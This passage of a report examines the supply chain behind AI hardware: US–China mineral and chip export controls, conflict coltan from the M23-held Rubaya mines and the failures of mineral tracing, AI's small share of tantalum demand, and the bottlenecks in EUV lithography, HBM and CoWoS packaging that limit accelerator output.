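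A formal truce doesn't guarantee deliveries either. *Chinese Rare-Earth Suppliers Suspend Shipments to the US* (Li, 2026) reports that several suppliers had refused American orders since August 2026 because they feared Beijing's reaction. The report relies on unnamed sources, but if it is correct, the Chinese government can reduce supply without changing any rules.

### Do mineral and chip controls deter each other?

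The timing suggests that they do, at least in part. In May 2025, during the magnet shortage, the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restriction in July, after the two countries agreed to restart rare-earth shipments. China's October rules came ten days after the American blacklist rule, and the truce suspended both. Each government seems to have learned that the other could hurt it quickly.

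But the truce also covered tariffs and soybeans, so it is hard to say how much the minerals contributed. When China extended its own tariff pause on 9 November 2026, the State Council's tariff commission warned that it might respond if the United States replaced tariffs ruled invalid with new ones, but its notice didn't mention chips (Xinhuanet, 2026).

The older controls also remain in place. China still requires licences for the seven rare earths, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the ban on sales to the American military remains. On the American side, NVIDIA assumed no sales of data-centre AI chips to China in its forecast for the third quarter of 2026, according to SunMedia. If fear of retaliation is influencing policy, it has discouraged new restrictions but has not led to the removal of most old ones.

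The two governments may also be buying time, the United States to build refineries and China to improve its own chips. If so, their restraint should weaken as either side becomes less dependent on the other. Extensions of two months, when markets had expected six months or a year, suggest that neither government wants a long commitment. A Chinese trade researcher quoted by Global Times instead called the latest extension a sign of "goodwill and flexibility".

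### Reducing dependence on China

Stockpiles are the quickest protection if they are filled before the shortage. In February 2026 the Trump administration announced Project Vault, a stockpile of critical minerals with about $12 billion in public and private money. A large gallium reserve would be cheap. American manufacturers use only about 20 tonnes of the metal a year (not counting the gallium in imported wafers and chips), which would cost $20 million at $1,000 a kilogram. Buying during an embargo is more expensive because the purchases themselves push up the price.

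US limits on exports of tungsten scrap can also help within months. Worn-out cutting tools and drill bits contain a lot of tungsten, and the United States has had no commercial tungsten mine since 2015. The limits add to American supply only if domestic recyclers can process the scrap. They also take scrap away from recyclers abroad, some in allied countries that are also trying to depend less on China.

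Adding gallium recovery to an existing alumina refinery takes roughly one to three years. In 2025 Alcoa and Japanese partners, with support from three governments, planned a plant in Western Australia that would make about 100 tonnes a year. Its first output was due around the end of 2026. The Greek company Metlen aims to make 50 tonnes a year by 2028. Together, the two plants could supply several times what American manufacturers use directly. But they would be vulnerable if China let prices collapse again, so they will probably need guaranteed buyers.

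Building a supply of rare earths outside China takes many years. China cut off shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010, and the following year Japan began to finance Lynas, an Australian company that mines rare earths and refines them in Malaysia. More than a decade later, Japan still bought over half its rare earths from China. In 2025 the United States went further than Japan and guaranteed its main producer, MP Materials, a minimum price for ten years. China's October rules would slow such projects further by restricting exports of the extraction machines and furnaces that new refineries need.

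Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, is meant to coordinate these efforts. Its member countries have signed a non-binding declaration on securing the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom were among the first members, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. Between them the members have ore, refineries, chip factories and money, but the group produces no metal itself, so it can't increase supply faster than the projects its members fund allow. China restricted dual-use exports to Japan in January 2026, less than a month after Japan signed.

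## Mining deaths, armed conflict and the tracing of minerals

According to Swissinfo, Congo and Rwanda produced about 60 per cent of the world's tantalum in 2024. Manufacturers use the metal in capacitors. The mines around the Congolese town of Rubaya provide around 15 per cent of the world's supply. People there dig the ore by hand, and an armed group taxes it. Landslides there have killed hundreds of people in 2026.

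### Rubaya under M23

Thousands of people work at Rubaya each day with basic tools, for a few dollars each, according to The Northern Miner's *Near 400 feared dead in DRC mine collapse*. They dig pits and tunnels into the hillsides and wash the coltan for sale to traders. A former miner told the Associated Press that one pit can hold up to 500 people. The tunnels run parallel and nobody maintains them, so a single collapse can affect many pits (WYSU, *Mine collapses in eastern Congo, leaving at least 200 dead*, 2026).

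The March 23 Movement (M23), a rebel group led mainly by members of the Tutsi minority, captured the mines at the end of April 2024. UN investigators estimate that thousands of Rwandan soldiers operate in support of the group. Rwanda has long denied backing M23, but its diplomats told a US congressional subcommittee in January 2026 that the country engages in "security co-ordination" with it.

The usual estimate of M23's income from Rubaya, $800,000 a month, comes from the UN Group of Experts, investigators who report to the Security Council. It is based on a tax of $7 a kilogram on about 120 tonnes a month, which makes $840,000 (The Star, *Mist and metal*, 2025). However, a year-long investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026), found that traders pay $4 a kilogram to M23 and $3 to the Rwandan government, which would bring M23 only $480,000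 on 120 tonnes. M23 officials instead told visiting Reuters reporters that the tax was 15 per cent of the coltan's value, according to Daily Maverick (2025).

Other estimates range from $300,000 to $1 million a month. The lower figure comes from a UN briefing cited in *M23 rebels reject accusations of gold theft from eastern Congo mine* (Miridzhanian, 2025). All the estimates depend on tonnages that outsiders can't measure directly, so $800,000 is a rough figure.

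Miners also face violence from the people who control the site. allAfrica's *M23 Fighters Abused Miners and Trafficked Gold and Coltan to Rwanda* (2026) reports Amnesty International's findings from interviews with 26 people about Rubaya and the Lomera gold mine. Amnesty documented the killing of 18 miners, of whom ten were beaten to death, two were shot, and six were found dead after being abducted. M23 fighters also forced miners to work underground, often for more than a week at a time. The 26 interviews can establish that these abuses happen, but not how often they happen.

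The Congolese organisation CFDD-RDC recorded 254 children in mining work, about 150 abductions and 112 cases of rape and other gender-based violence between May and September 2026, according to allAfrica's *L'ONG CFDD-RDC alerte sur des violations des droits humains* (2026). It has asked for independent investigations, but investigators would need M23's permission to enter the mines.

### The collapses of January and March 2026

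On 28 January 2026, after heavy rain, a landslide brought down several of the mines at Rubaya. A spokesman for the M23-appointed governor said more than 200 people were dead. Local civil society groups counted at least 300 dead and about 100 missing, including traders, women and children, according to Le Soft International's *Plus de 300 morts à Rubaya* (2026). The Northern Miner's figure of up to 400 matches the groups' counts of dead and missing combined.

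The rebel authorities temporarily halted digging. In early March another landslide hit the site, and Congo's mines ministry said it had killed more than 200 people. M23 officials said that five had died and that bombing had caused the collapse. Daily Sabah's *Deadly mine collapse, rebel clashes worsen Eastern DRC crisis* applies M23's account to the January disaster, but the rebels had already announced more than 200 deaths in January, so the account almost certainly refers to the March landslide. The same article quotes a miner who said he had helped to recover more than 200 bodies and feared that the people controlling the mine were understating the death toll.

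*Amnesty alleges killings and torture at M23-controlled mines in eastern DR Congo* (Boechat, 2026) gives about 200 deaths for January and at least 200 for March. The January figure of 200 is credible as a minimum because it came from the side with a reason to play the disaster down. The March toll is less certain because the ministry doesn't control the site and uses the deaths as evidence against M23 and Rwanda, though the miner's account supports the ministry's number.

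M23 blamed the January collapse on exceptional weather, said that poverty and government mismanagement drive people into dangerous work, and pointed to deadly accidents at mines under state control. Hand-dug tunnels collapse under any authority, so M23 is not the only cause of the deaths. But in 2025 a supervisor it had appointed told the BBC that his department monitored safety and ordered people out of dangerous tunnels. According to the Congolese government, accidents at Rubaya killed more than 300 people that year.

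### From the pit to the server

Traders take the coltan by motorbike and car to Goma, a city on the Rwandan border that M23 captured in January 2025. At roadblocks they show receipts for the tax. According to allAfrica's *Who Buys Rwanda's Smuggled Coltan?* (2026), smugglers once crossed the border by long routes at night, but many now use Goma's main crossing in full view of Rwandan officials. In Rwanda, the smuggled ore often ends up in the same consignments as local ore. Exporters in Kigali, the capital, truck it to Dar es Salaam in Tanzania and ship it from there, mostly to China.

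Smelters use heat and acid to extract the tantalum and turn it into powder and wire. About five companies, including Kemet, Kyocera AVX and Vishay, dominate the next stage, making capacitors. Electronics manufacturers then solder the capacitors onto boards for phones, cars and servers.

The ore is mixed with other ore twice on this route, first in Rwanda and then in the smelter. The first mixing can sometimes be detected. German researchers developed a test that identifies where coltan came from by its chemical composition, but Rwanda has questioned its reliability and refused to apply it. An ordinary laboratory test can also raise suspicion. Global Witness saw a sample with a tantalum grade above 41 per cent, much higher than is usual for Rwandan coltan. After smelting, nobody can tell whether tantalum metal came from Rubaya or Australia.

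Trade statistics also suggest that a great deal of Congolese ore is exported from Rwanda labelled as Rwandan. Rwanda's official coltan exports rose from 1,046 tonnes in 2021 to 2,743 tonnes in 2025. Argus Media (2026) reports that China alone imported 2,865 tonnes from Rwanda in 2025, more than Rwanda's reported exports to all countries. Shipping delays and differences in customs classification could account for a gap of this size. The rise since 2021 is harder to explain, and Rwanda doesn't publish the mine-by-mine output figures that would let outsiders check whether its own mines could have produced so much.

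### Why tags and audits fail

An industry scheme called ITSCI began tagging minerals in the region in 2010. Rwandan officials are supposed to attach a numbered tag to each bag of ore to show that it came from an approved mine. But anyone with a spare tag can put it on a bag of ore from somewhere else. Four traders told Global Witness that smuggled coltan from Rubaya received ITSCI tags. One said that Rwandan mining officials bring him as many tags as he needs, and another said he picks his up in a Congolese border town.

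ITSCI disputes the scale of this smuggling because the amount of tantalum ore it tagged in Rwanda rose by only about 300 tonnes in 2024. Smuggling 120 tonnes a month from May would have brought in 960 tonnes by December. Global Witness replies that smuggling was already heavy before M23 took the mines, so the new flow may have replaced an older one. Some coltan may also have left Rwanda without tags, since other countries recorded about 500 tonnes more in imports from Rwanda that year than Rwanda recorded in exports. ITSCI's objection is a good reason to doubt any precise estimate of the laundered share, but not to dismiss the traders' accounts.

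ITSCI has suspended or expelled six coltan exporters since 2024 and reinstated two of them. Some suspended exporters have moved to a rival scheme, Better Mining, which doesn't publish its members' names. Better Mining denies having tagged ore from the conflict.

Only a few smelters process tantalum, so they are the obvious place to check. The Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body, has auditors examine how smelters vet their suppliers. Global Witness identified eight smelters that processed most of Rwanda's coltan between 2023 and September 2025. All eight passed the audits, but Global Witness concludes that at least four probably processed ore linked to the conflict.

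Auditors usually can't see what other smelters bought, so they can't add up a mine's sales to check whether they exceed its production. If a Rwandan mine produces 10 tonnes a year and three smelters each buy 10 tonnes that supposedly came from it that year, each purchase looks plausible to the smelter's auditor, although 20 of the 30 tonnes must have come from somewhere else.

The Responsible Minerals Initiative calls the criticism unfounded. It says that ore can sit in a warehouse for more than a year before it reaches a smelter, so auditors may not yet have examined some of the shipments in question. This delay could explain individual cases, but auditors still lack the missing sales figures.

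Global Witness relies heavily on anonymous traders and customs records, and several companies deny its findings. Halcyon, a trading firm in the United Arab Emirates, objects that no evidence ties any of its purchases to Rubaya. Such evidence would be very hard to get after the ore has been mixed twice. The evidence that Rubaya's ore reaches the world market is much stronger than the evidence against any single buyer. However, UN investigators have separately named one exporter, Boss Mining Solution, as a buyer of Rubaya coltan. The company's head, Eddy Habimana, denied this to Reuters, according to Miningmx's *UN names Rwandan firm in Congo mineral trafficking*.

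### The rules and their effects on miners

The main American rule is section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It covers companies that report to the US securities regulator and whose products need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold. Each year they must disclose whether these minerals came from Congo or a neighbouring country, and if so, how they checked the source. The law doesn't ban companies from buying minerals from these countries.

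The rule has since grown weaker. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that the government could not force companies to state that their products had "not been found to be DRC conflict free". In 2017 the regulator's staff said they would not recommend action against companies that skipped the most demanding part of the report. Apple and some other companies stopped listing their smelters in their 2024 reports. Apple says it told its suppliers to suspend purchases from Congo and Rwanda because it feared certification no longer worked there. In June 2026 Global Witness was still urging the US government to strengthen and enforce the law.

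The European Union's regulation, in force since 2021, requires importers of the same four minerals to check their suppliers. It applies to ores and metals but not to finished goods, so a company importing servers that contain capacitors has no obligations under it. In 2025 the EU recognised the Responsible Minerals Initiative's smelter audits, and Global Witness says importers can now rely on them to show that they comply.

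Western buyers have changed suppliers, but this has had less effect than it appears. American imports of tantalum ore from Congo and Rwanda have fallen to zero, while China's imports from Rwanda rose by 82 per cent between 2023 and 2025. But Chinese smelters process most of Rwanda's ore, and the United States is the largest importer of tantalum from China, so some of the tantalum that American companies stopped buying as ore probably still reaches them as metal.

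When legal buyers disappear, miners' families can suffer badly. In September 2010, soon after the American law passed, Congo's president suspended hand mining in the east for about six months. Many foreign smelters then refused untagged ore from the region. The economists Dominic Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea studied villages near the affected mines in *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (2016). Their most cautious estimate is that infant deaths rose from 60 to 146 per 1,000 births, apparently because mothers could afford less health care.

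Violence seems to have increased too. *More Legislation, More Violence?* (Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt, 2018) linked the American law to more battles, looting and attacks on civilians. One explanation is that armed groups that could no longer tax a mine robbed people instead. Both studies concern a sudden loss of buyers, which Congo's own ban partly caused, so they are better evidence about the effects of boycotts than about those of disclosure.

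Amnesty wants all countries and companies to stop buying coltan from Rwanda until its government proves that the country no longer receives smuggled ore. Global Witness would allow purchases if the buyer has directly checked the ore's origin before export, which would let honest Rwandan miners keep selling. Either policy would need Chinese smelters to take part. Otherwise M23 could still sell to most of its customers, and miners who followed the rules might lose their buyers. Argus warns that some of the poorest and most isolated parts of Congo depend heavily on income from tantalum mining.

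Sanctions on individual traders have had similar trouble. In August 2025, the United States sanctioned East Rise, a Hong Kong company that bought Rwandan coltan, but its Rwandan supplier, Tawotin, found another buyer. The UN Security Council has renewed its own Congo sanctions until July 2027 (United Nations, *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2825 (2026), Security Council Extends Sanctions Regime*, 2026). A peace deal that Congo and Rwanda signed in December 2025 has not ended the fighting, and UN experts have since accused all sides of violating it, Newsday reports.

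### How much of this AI causes

NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon all list smelters that Global Witness connects to Rubaya. None of the three companies replied to the group's questions. The lists cover everything a company sells, and a smelter may process ore from many countries. Rubaya tantalum could therefore be in AI servers, but the lists don't establish that any particular server contains it.

Manufacturers don't publish how much tantalum goes into AI hardware, but scaling up Schön and colleagues' figure for an ordinary server by weight gives a rough estimate of about 35 grams for a Vera Rubin rack. If manufacturers built 100,000 racks in a year, with 7.2 million GPUs, they would use about 3.5 tonnes of tantalum. The world mines a little over 2,000 tonnes a year, so AI's share would be under 0.2 per cent.

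The true figure could be several times higher, because AI boards draw large currents that change quickly and may need more capacitors, but the chemical analysis of an NVIDIA A100 found no tantalum. Even with ten times as much per rack, AI's share would stay below 2 per cent. The rest goes into phones, laptops, cars, jet engines, surgical implants and other products.

If AI manufacturers buy from all the world's mines in proportion to each mine's output, the same percentages apply to M23's income, and AI would account for between $1,300 and $13,000 of the $800,000 a month.

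Even this probably overstates what AI causes, meaning what would not happen without it. If AI companies stopped buying tantalum, the price would fall slightly and other manufacturers would buy most of the tantalum this freed up. M23 did not start its rebellion for coltan, and the wider war is almost three decades old. Global Witness notes that the group showed little interest in minerals at first. Daily Maverick reports that, according to the US government, a pro-government militia held Rubaya before M23 did.

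Every industry that buys tantalum could use this reasoning to excuse itself, yet their combined demand makes the ore worth taxing. The estimate also covers one year of hardware, and AI's share will grow if AI companies keep building faster than other users of tantalum. For now, AI is a small part of a problem that the whole electronics industry shares.

An ordinary server contains 200 times as much tin as tantalum. At that ratio, 100,000 racks would need roughly 700 tonnes of tin, again about 0.2 per cent of world mine output. On the Indonesian tin islands of Bangka and Belitung, pit walls collapse on miners, and dredging at sea stirs up silt that smothers coral and damages fishing grounds. This tin does not fund a rebel army, and the American disclosure rule does not cover it because the rule applies only to minerals from Congo and its neighbours.

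## How AI chips are made and what limits their number

Chipmakers use tin in solder and also to produce the light in EUV lithography machines. In each machine, a nozzle shoots about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger one turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose many of their electrons. The plasma gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), and a curved mirror sends this light into the rest of the machine.

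### Printing the pattern

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon and reflects about 70 per cent of the light. After ten reflections less than 3 per cent remains (0.7¹⁰ = 0.028), so the source has to be very powerful. One of the reflecting surfaces is the photomask, a plate with the pattern for one layer of the chip. The mirrors shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size and project it onto the wafer, one rectangle of about 26 by 33 millimetres at a time.

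The narrowest line that a machine can print in a regular pattern is roughly:

d = k × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the rest of the process. Most EUV machines have an NA of 0.33. If k is 0.3, they can print lines about 12 nanometres wide. The best machines of the previous type use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an NA of 1.35, so with the same k they can print lines about 43 nanometres wide.

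A fab without EUV can still make finer lines by splitting one layer's pattern over several exposures and etching after each. Every extra exposure takes time and must line up with the others to within a few nanometres. Lin notes that the Chinese foundry SMIC reportedly used DUV machines to make 7-nanometre chips for Huawei's phones. The consultancy Deloitte describes the method as effective but much slower and more expensive.

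ASML's main advantages are its optics and the years it has spent making the machine's parts work together. Its German supplier Zeiss says that if one of the mirrors were as big as Germany, the highest bump would be less than a millimetre. ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers didn't use the technology for mass production until around 2019. Its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, gave up on EUV during that time.

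An EUV machine needs other equipment to work, much of it Japanese. Before exposure, a machine called a track coats the wafer with light-sensitive chemicals. According to Lin, in about 2021 Tokyo Electron and Screen made 96 per cent of these machines, and Japanese firms supplied 53 per cent of advanced photomasks.

### Building transistors

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on a gate controls whether current flows through a channel of silicon. In the 3-nanometre process that TSMC uses for NVIDIA's Rubin, the channel is an upright fin with the gate on three sides. In the newer 2-nanometre process, the gate surrounds the channel, which reduces the current that leaks through when the switch is off.

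To make the newer kind of transistor, the fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium and etches them into narrow strips. It then dissolves the silicon-germanium, which leaves thin silicon sheets hanging one above another. Deposition machines coat the sheets with an insulator and fill the gaps with metal to form the gate, adding some of the material one layer of atoms at a time. Above the transistors, the fab builds a dozen or more levels of wiring by etching trenches, filling them with copper and polishing the surface flat.

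The American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research and Japan's Tokyo Electron dominate the market for this equipment. Lin reports that the two American companies sell 84 per cent of the tools for etching conducting materials. The Chinese firm AMEC has sold etching machines for TSMC's 7- and 5-nanometre lines, but not for etching the finest features on those lines.

Samsung and Intel can buy the same machines as TSMC, but they make far fewer leading-edge chips for other companies. One reason is yield, the share of dies that work. If defects fall on the wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, a die with an area of A square centimetres escapes them all with probability:

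Y = e^(−A × D)

A small increase in a foundry's defect rate lowers the yield of AI accelerators much more than that of phone chips, because accelerators use larger chips. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 90 per cent of phone chips with an area of 1 square centimetre would have no defects. The processor in NVIDIA's H100, an accelerator from 2022, measures 8.14 square centimetres, and only 44 per cent of these would have no defects. At a competing foundry with twice the defect rate, the shares would fall to 82 per cent for the phone chips and 20 per cent for the H100 processors. Real yields are higher because designers include spare circuits and switch off faulty ones. Epoch AI assumes yields of 50 to 85 per cent.

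TSMC also learns from the defects on far more wafers than its competitors do. To switch foundries, a customer has to redesign its chip for the new foundry's process, which can take a year or more. Shortages make switching more worthwhile. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) note that Tesla has given some of its AI chip work to Samsung while also using TSMC.

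### Stacking memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) begins as ordinary memory circuits on a wafer. The manufacturer etches thousands of deep holes through the circuits, fills them with copper, and grinds the wafer down from the back until it is thinner than a sheet of paper. It then stacks eight, twelve or more dies on a base die that handles communication with the processor. HBM4, the generation used in Rubin, has 2,048 data connections per stack, compared with 64 on an ordinary memory module.

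One bad layer can ruin a whole stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If each of twelve layers has a 99 per cent chance of working, only 89 per cent of the stacks will work. The holes for the wiring between layers also take up room on each die. For both reasons, HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory, and Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4.

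SK Hynix melts the solder in the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with liquid resin. Samsung and Micron have mostly pressed the dies together one by one with a film between them. Getting customers to approve their stacks is much of the difficulty for competitors, because accelerator companies test a new stack for heat, speed and reliability over many months. Samsung announced a twelve-layer version of the previous generation, HBM3E, in February 2024, but NVIDIA reportedly didn't approve it until September 2025. Samsung's market share then roughly doubled within a year, so a competitor can catch up in HBM much faster than in EUV.

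### Joining memory and processor

TSMC makes the interposer for CoWoS packaging in much the same way as a chip. It has fine wiring on top and copper-filled holes that run down to the underside. Tens of thousands of tiny solder bumps connect the processor and the memory stacks to it. According to SemiAnalysis, the H100's processor sits between six stacks, five of which are functioning memory and one of which is a dummy.

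Heat is the main problem. Silicon, copper and resin expand by different amounts, so a large package can warp until some of the bumps lose contact. NVIDIA's newer chips need interposers too large to make economically from one piece of silicon, so TSMC embeds small silicon bridges in a layer of moulded resin, a version called CoWoS-L. Yields were low at first, but Epoch AI reports that a design change fixed this by late 2024.

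A failed package also destroys the good processor and memory inside it. Epoch AI estimates that the parts and manufacturing for NVIDIA's H200 cost about $3,480, so customers have good reason to stay with a packaging company they trust. But they have alternatives besides Amkor and other packaging specialists. Chiam and colleagues report that Amazon and Google have begun to use Intel's EMIB method.

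The interposer sits on a substrate, which needs insulating film between its layers of wiring. Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company best known for the seasoning MSG, makes nearly all of the film used in substrates for high-performance processors. The film, called ABF (Ajinomoto Build-up Film), is a resin full of fine glass-like particles. Substrate makers press it onto a core, drill holes in it with a laser, plate it with copper, and repeat this for each layer of wiring.

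Other chemical companies can make similar films, but the film has to stick to copper, insulate well and barely expand when heated. Substrate makers and chip designers would need to test a replacement for a long time, and switching would save them little because the film is so cheap compared with the chip.

### How the limit has moved

Spending on components for AI chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI data published in May 2026. HBM accounted for almost two-thirds of the increase.

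| Component | Four designers' share of supply, late 2024 | Share, late 2025 | Spending, 2024 | Spending, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 98% | 84% | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| HBM | 64% | 97% | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
| Leading-edge logic | 7% (whole year) | 10% (whole year) | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Boards and other parts | no figure | no figure | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion |

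In late 2024 and early 2025 the four companies used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, which limited how many accelerators they could make. TSMC then expanded that capacity, and their share of it settled at 80 to 85 per cent. Meanwhile their share of HBM rose sharply, partly because their new chips carried more memory and partly because American export controls had removed China as a buyer.

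Unlike HBM, leading-edge logic went mostly into phones and personal computers. Epoch AI estimates in its summary that the four designers accounted for about 11 per cent of it, and its other estimates range from 7 per cent for 2024 to 12 per cent for 2025. AI companies that wanted more logic wafers could therefore outbid phone makers, whereas for HBM they were mostly bidding against each other.

The CoWoS and HBM shares are not directly comparable. Epoch AI measures CoWoS use against estimated capacity, so 98 per cent means that the packaging lines were almost fully used. It measures HBM purchases against the value of all HBM sold, so 97 per cent shows who bought the memory but not whether the factories could have made more. Better evidence of the HBM shortage is that SK Hynix and Micron had sold their whole output for the year, and customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production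 lines and EUV machines.

Epoch AI expected HBM to remain scarce through 2027 and logic to become a more serious limit over the next few years. Chiam and colleagues had already argued in March 2026 that TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers were one of the biggest limits, if not the biggest. NVIDIA, Google and Amazon are moving to that process at about the same time. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will use just under 60 per cent of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. These figures can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's 11 per cent because they exclude 5-nanometre wafers and include the other processors and network chips in AI servers.

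Packaging has also remained scarce. techsoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a TrendForce forecast that the CoWoS shortfall would shrink from about 20 per cent to 10 per cent during 2026. But in July TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). By September, 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre wafers and CoWoS were all in short supply, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). Wei said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would grow or shrink (Zheng, 2026, *TSMC's Quarterly Net Profit Hits a Record*).

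These accounts can be reconciled. Logic, memory and packaging can all be short at once, in the sense that customers want more of each than they can get, but output depends on whichever allows the fewest chips. Each designer also has its own supply contracts, so Google may be waiting for wafers while AMD is waiting for memory.

The total computing capacity of AI chips has also kept growing despite the shortages. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

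### Output as a minimum

Take a designer whose GPU has two logic dies and 288 gigabytes of HBM, like Rubin. Its supplies for one quarter, in invented but plausible numbers, are:

- 20,000 logic wafers, each with enough good dies for 18 GPUs, or 360,000 in all
- 86.4 million gigabytes of HBM, enough for 300,000 GPUs
- 22,000 CoWoS wafers with room for 15 packages each, enough for 330,000 GPUs

If 95 per cent of packages work, output is:

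0.95 × min(360,000, 300,000, 330,000) = 285,000

| Change in supply | Logic allows | HBM allows | Packaging allows | Working GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360,000 | 300,000 | 330,000 | 285,000 |
| 20% more packaging | 360,000 | 300,000 | 396,000 | 285,000 |
| 20% more HBM | 360,000 | 360,000 | 330,000 | 313,500 |
| 20% more of both | 360,000 | 360,000 | 396,000 | 342,000 |
| 20% less logic | 288,000 | 300,000 | 330,000 | 273,600 |

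Extra packaging capacity adds no chips while HBM limits output. Adding 20 per cent more HBM raises output by only 10 per cent, because packaging then becomes the limit. Better packaging yield raises output even with spare packaging capacity, because fewer HBM stacks are wasted. If 98 per cent of packages worked, the same supplies would produce 294,000 GPUs.

TSMC seems to plan this way. Chiam and colleagues explain that TSMC has no reason to build CoWoS lines for wafers it can't make. They also calculate that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 would make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, but only if NVIDIA could get enough memory and packaging.

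The fixed recipe is a simplification. Over a year or two, a designer can put less HBM on each chip, use cheaper memory for some tasks, or keep selling an older model made with a process that has more spare capacity. These changes allow more chips to be made, but usually make them less capable or less efficient.

### Scarce stages and irreplaceable ones

The stage that limits chip output in a given year may not be the hardest to replace, which matters for compute governance because it often starts from chokepoints. CoWoS packaging was the limit in late 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that TSMC then raised capacity from about 39,000 to 66,000 wafers a month in a year. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) reports an estimated 130,000 for the end of 2026 and a plan for 260,000 by 2028. EUV lithography machines were not the main limit during those years, but losing them would do far more lasting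 damage because only ASML sells them.

A government that wants to change how many accelerators the world makes next year therefore has the most influence at the scarce stage, where even a small cut reduces output. In the example, cutting HBM by 10 per cent would lower output by 10 per cent, while the same cut in logic would change nothing. A government that wants to stop another country from building its own leading-edge industry has more reason to focus on EUV machines, even in years when they are easy to get. Withholding HBM or CoWoS mostly affects AI, but withholding logic wafers also affects phones and personal computers.

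EUV machines, which are already irreplaceable in making AI chips, may eventually become the scarcest input too. SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, expects ASML's output of fewer than 100 EUV machines a year to become the limit on AI compute after 2028, according to Wallstreetcn (2026). Capital Regime Intelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence* reports that ASML plans to raise its capacity for standard EUV machines by about 30 per cent in 2027. That increase would delay the point at which EUV machines become the limit.

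### New factories in the United States and Japan

New logic capacity takes two to four years to build, or longer, according to Huxiu's *AI Chip Shortage Spreads* (2026). TSMC can't add more machines to its existing fabs because it has run out of cleanroom space, the nearly dust-free halls that house the machines. In the meantime, it is converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production. On TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, Wei gave dates for several new 3-nanometre fabs. The table also includes plans that other companies had announced by the end of 2025.

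| Factory | Product | Planned start of production |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Tainan (Taiwan) | 3-nanometre logic | First half of 2027; another fab in the first half of 2028 |
| TSMC, Arizona, second fab | 3-nanometre logic | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC, Kumamoto (Japan), second fab | 3-nanometre logic | 2028 |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido (Japan) | 2-nanometre logic | Fiscal year 2027 |
| Micron, Idaho | Memory wafers | Mid-2027 |
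| Amkor, Arizona | Advanced packaging | Early 2028 |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | HBM stacking | Second half of 2028 |

TSMC also expects to more than double its 2-nanometre output in 2027, mostly in Taiwan, and has sent a team to look at sites in Texas. Rapidus is the least certain entry in the table because it is a new company that has never mass-produced a chip.

The American fabs will not immediately make the United States self-sufficient. TSMC's first Arizona fab has made 4-nanometre chips since late 2024, but the most advanced packaging has remained in Taiwan. AsiaAI.FYI warns that some Arizona wafers may still have to be sent there for packaging as output grows. If Taiwan were cut off, American packaging capacity and imported memory would limit the number of finished accelerators, however many wafers Arizona produced.

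The memory shortage will take about as long to ease. In *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, the Washington think tank CSIS expects no relief from SK Hynix's new plants in the United States and South Korea before late 2027.

### China's factories

eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) confirms that ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, so Chinese fabs have to expand with DUV. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that a fab for Huawei's AI processors was due to start by the end of that year and two more in 2026, and that SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026. More fabs of this kind can produce more chips, but each chip will do less computation for the same electricity than one from a 3-nanometre line.

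China's AI chip output may depend more on memory than on logic. In December 2024, just before the American controls took effect, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers, enough for 1.75 million of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators, which use four each. Once the stockpile is gone, Chinese designers will need domestic or smuggled HBM. CXMT, China's largest HBM maker, planned to start mass-producing HBM3, a generation behind HBM3E, in 2026.

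China is also trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The team's biggest difficulty was getting optics as precise as those that Zeiss makes for ASML.

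## Workers, chemicals and emissions in hardware manufacture

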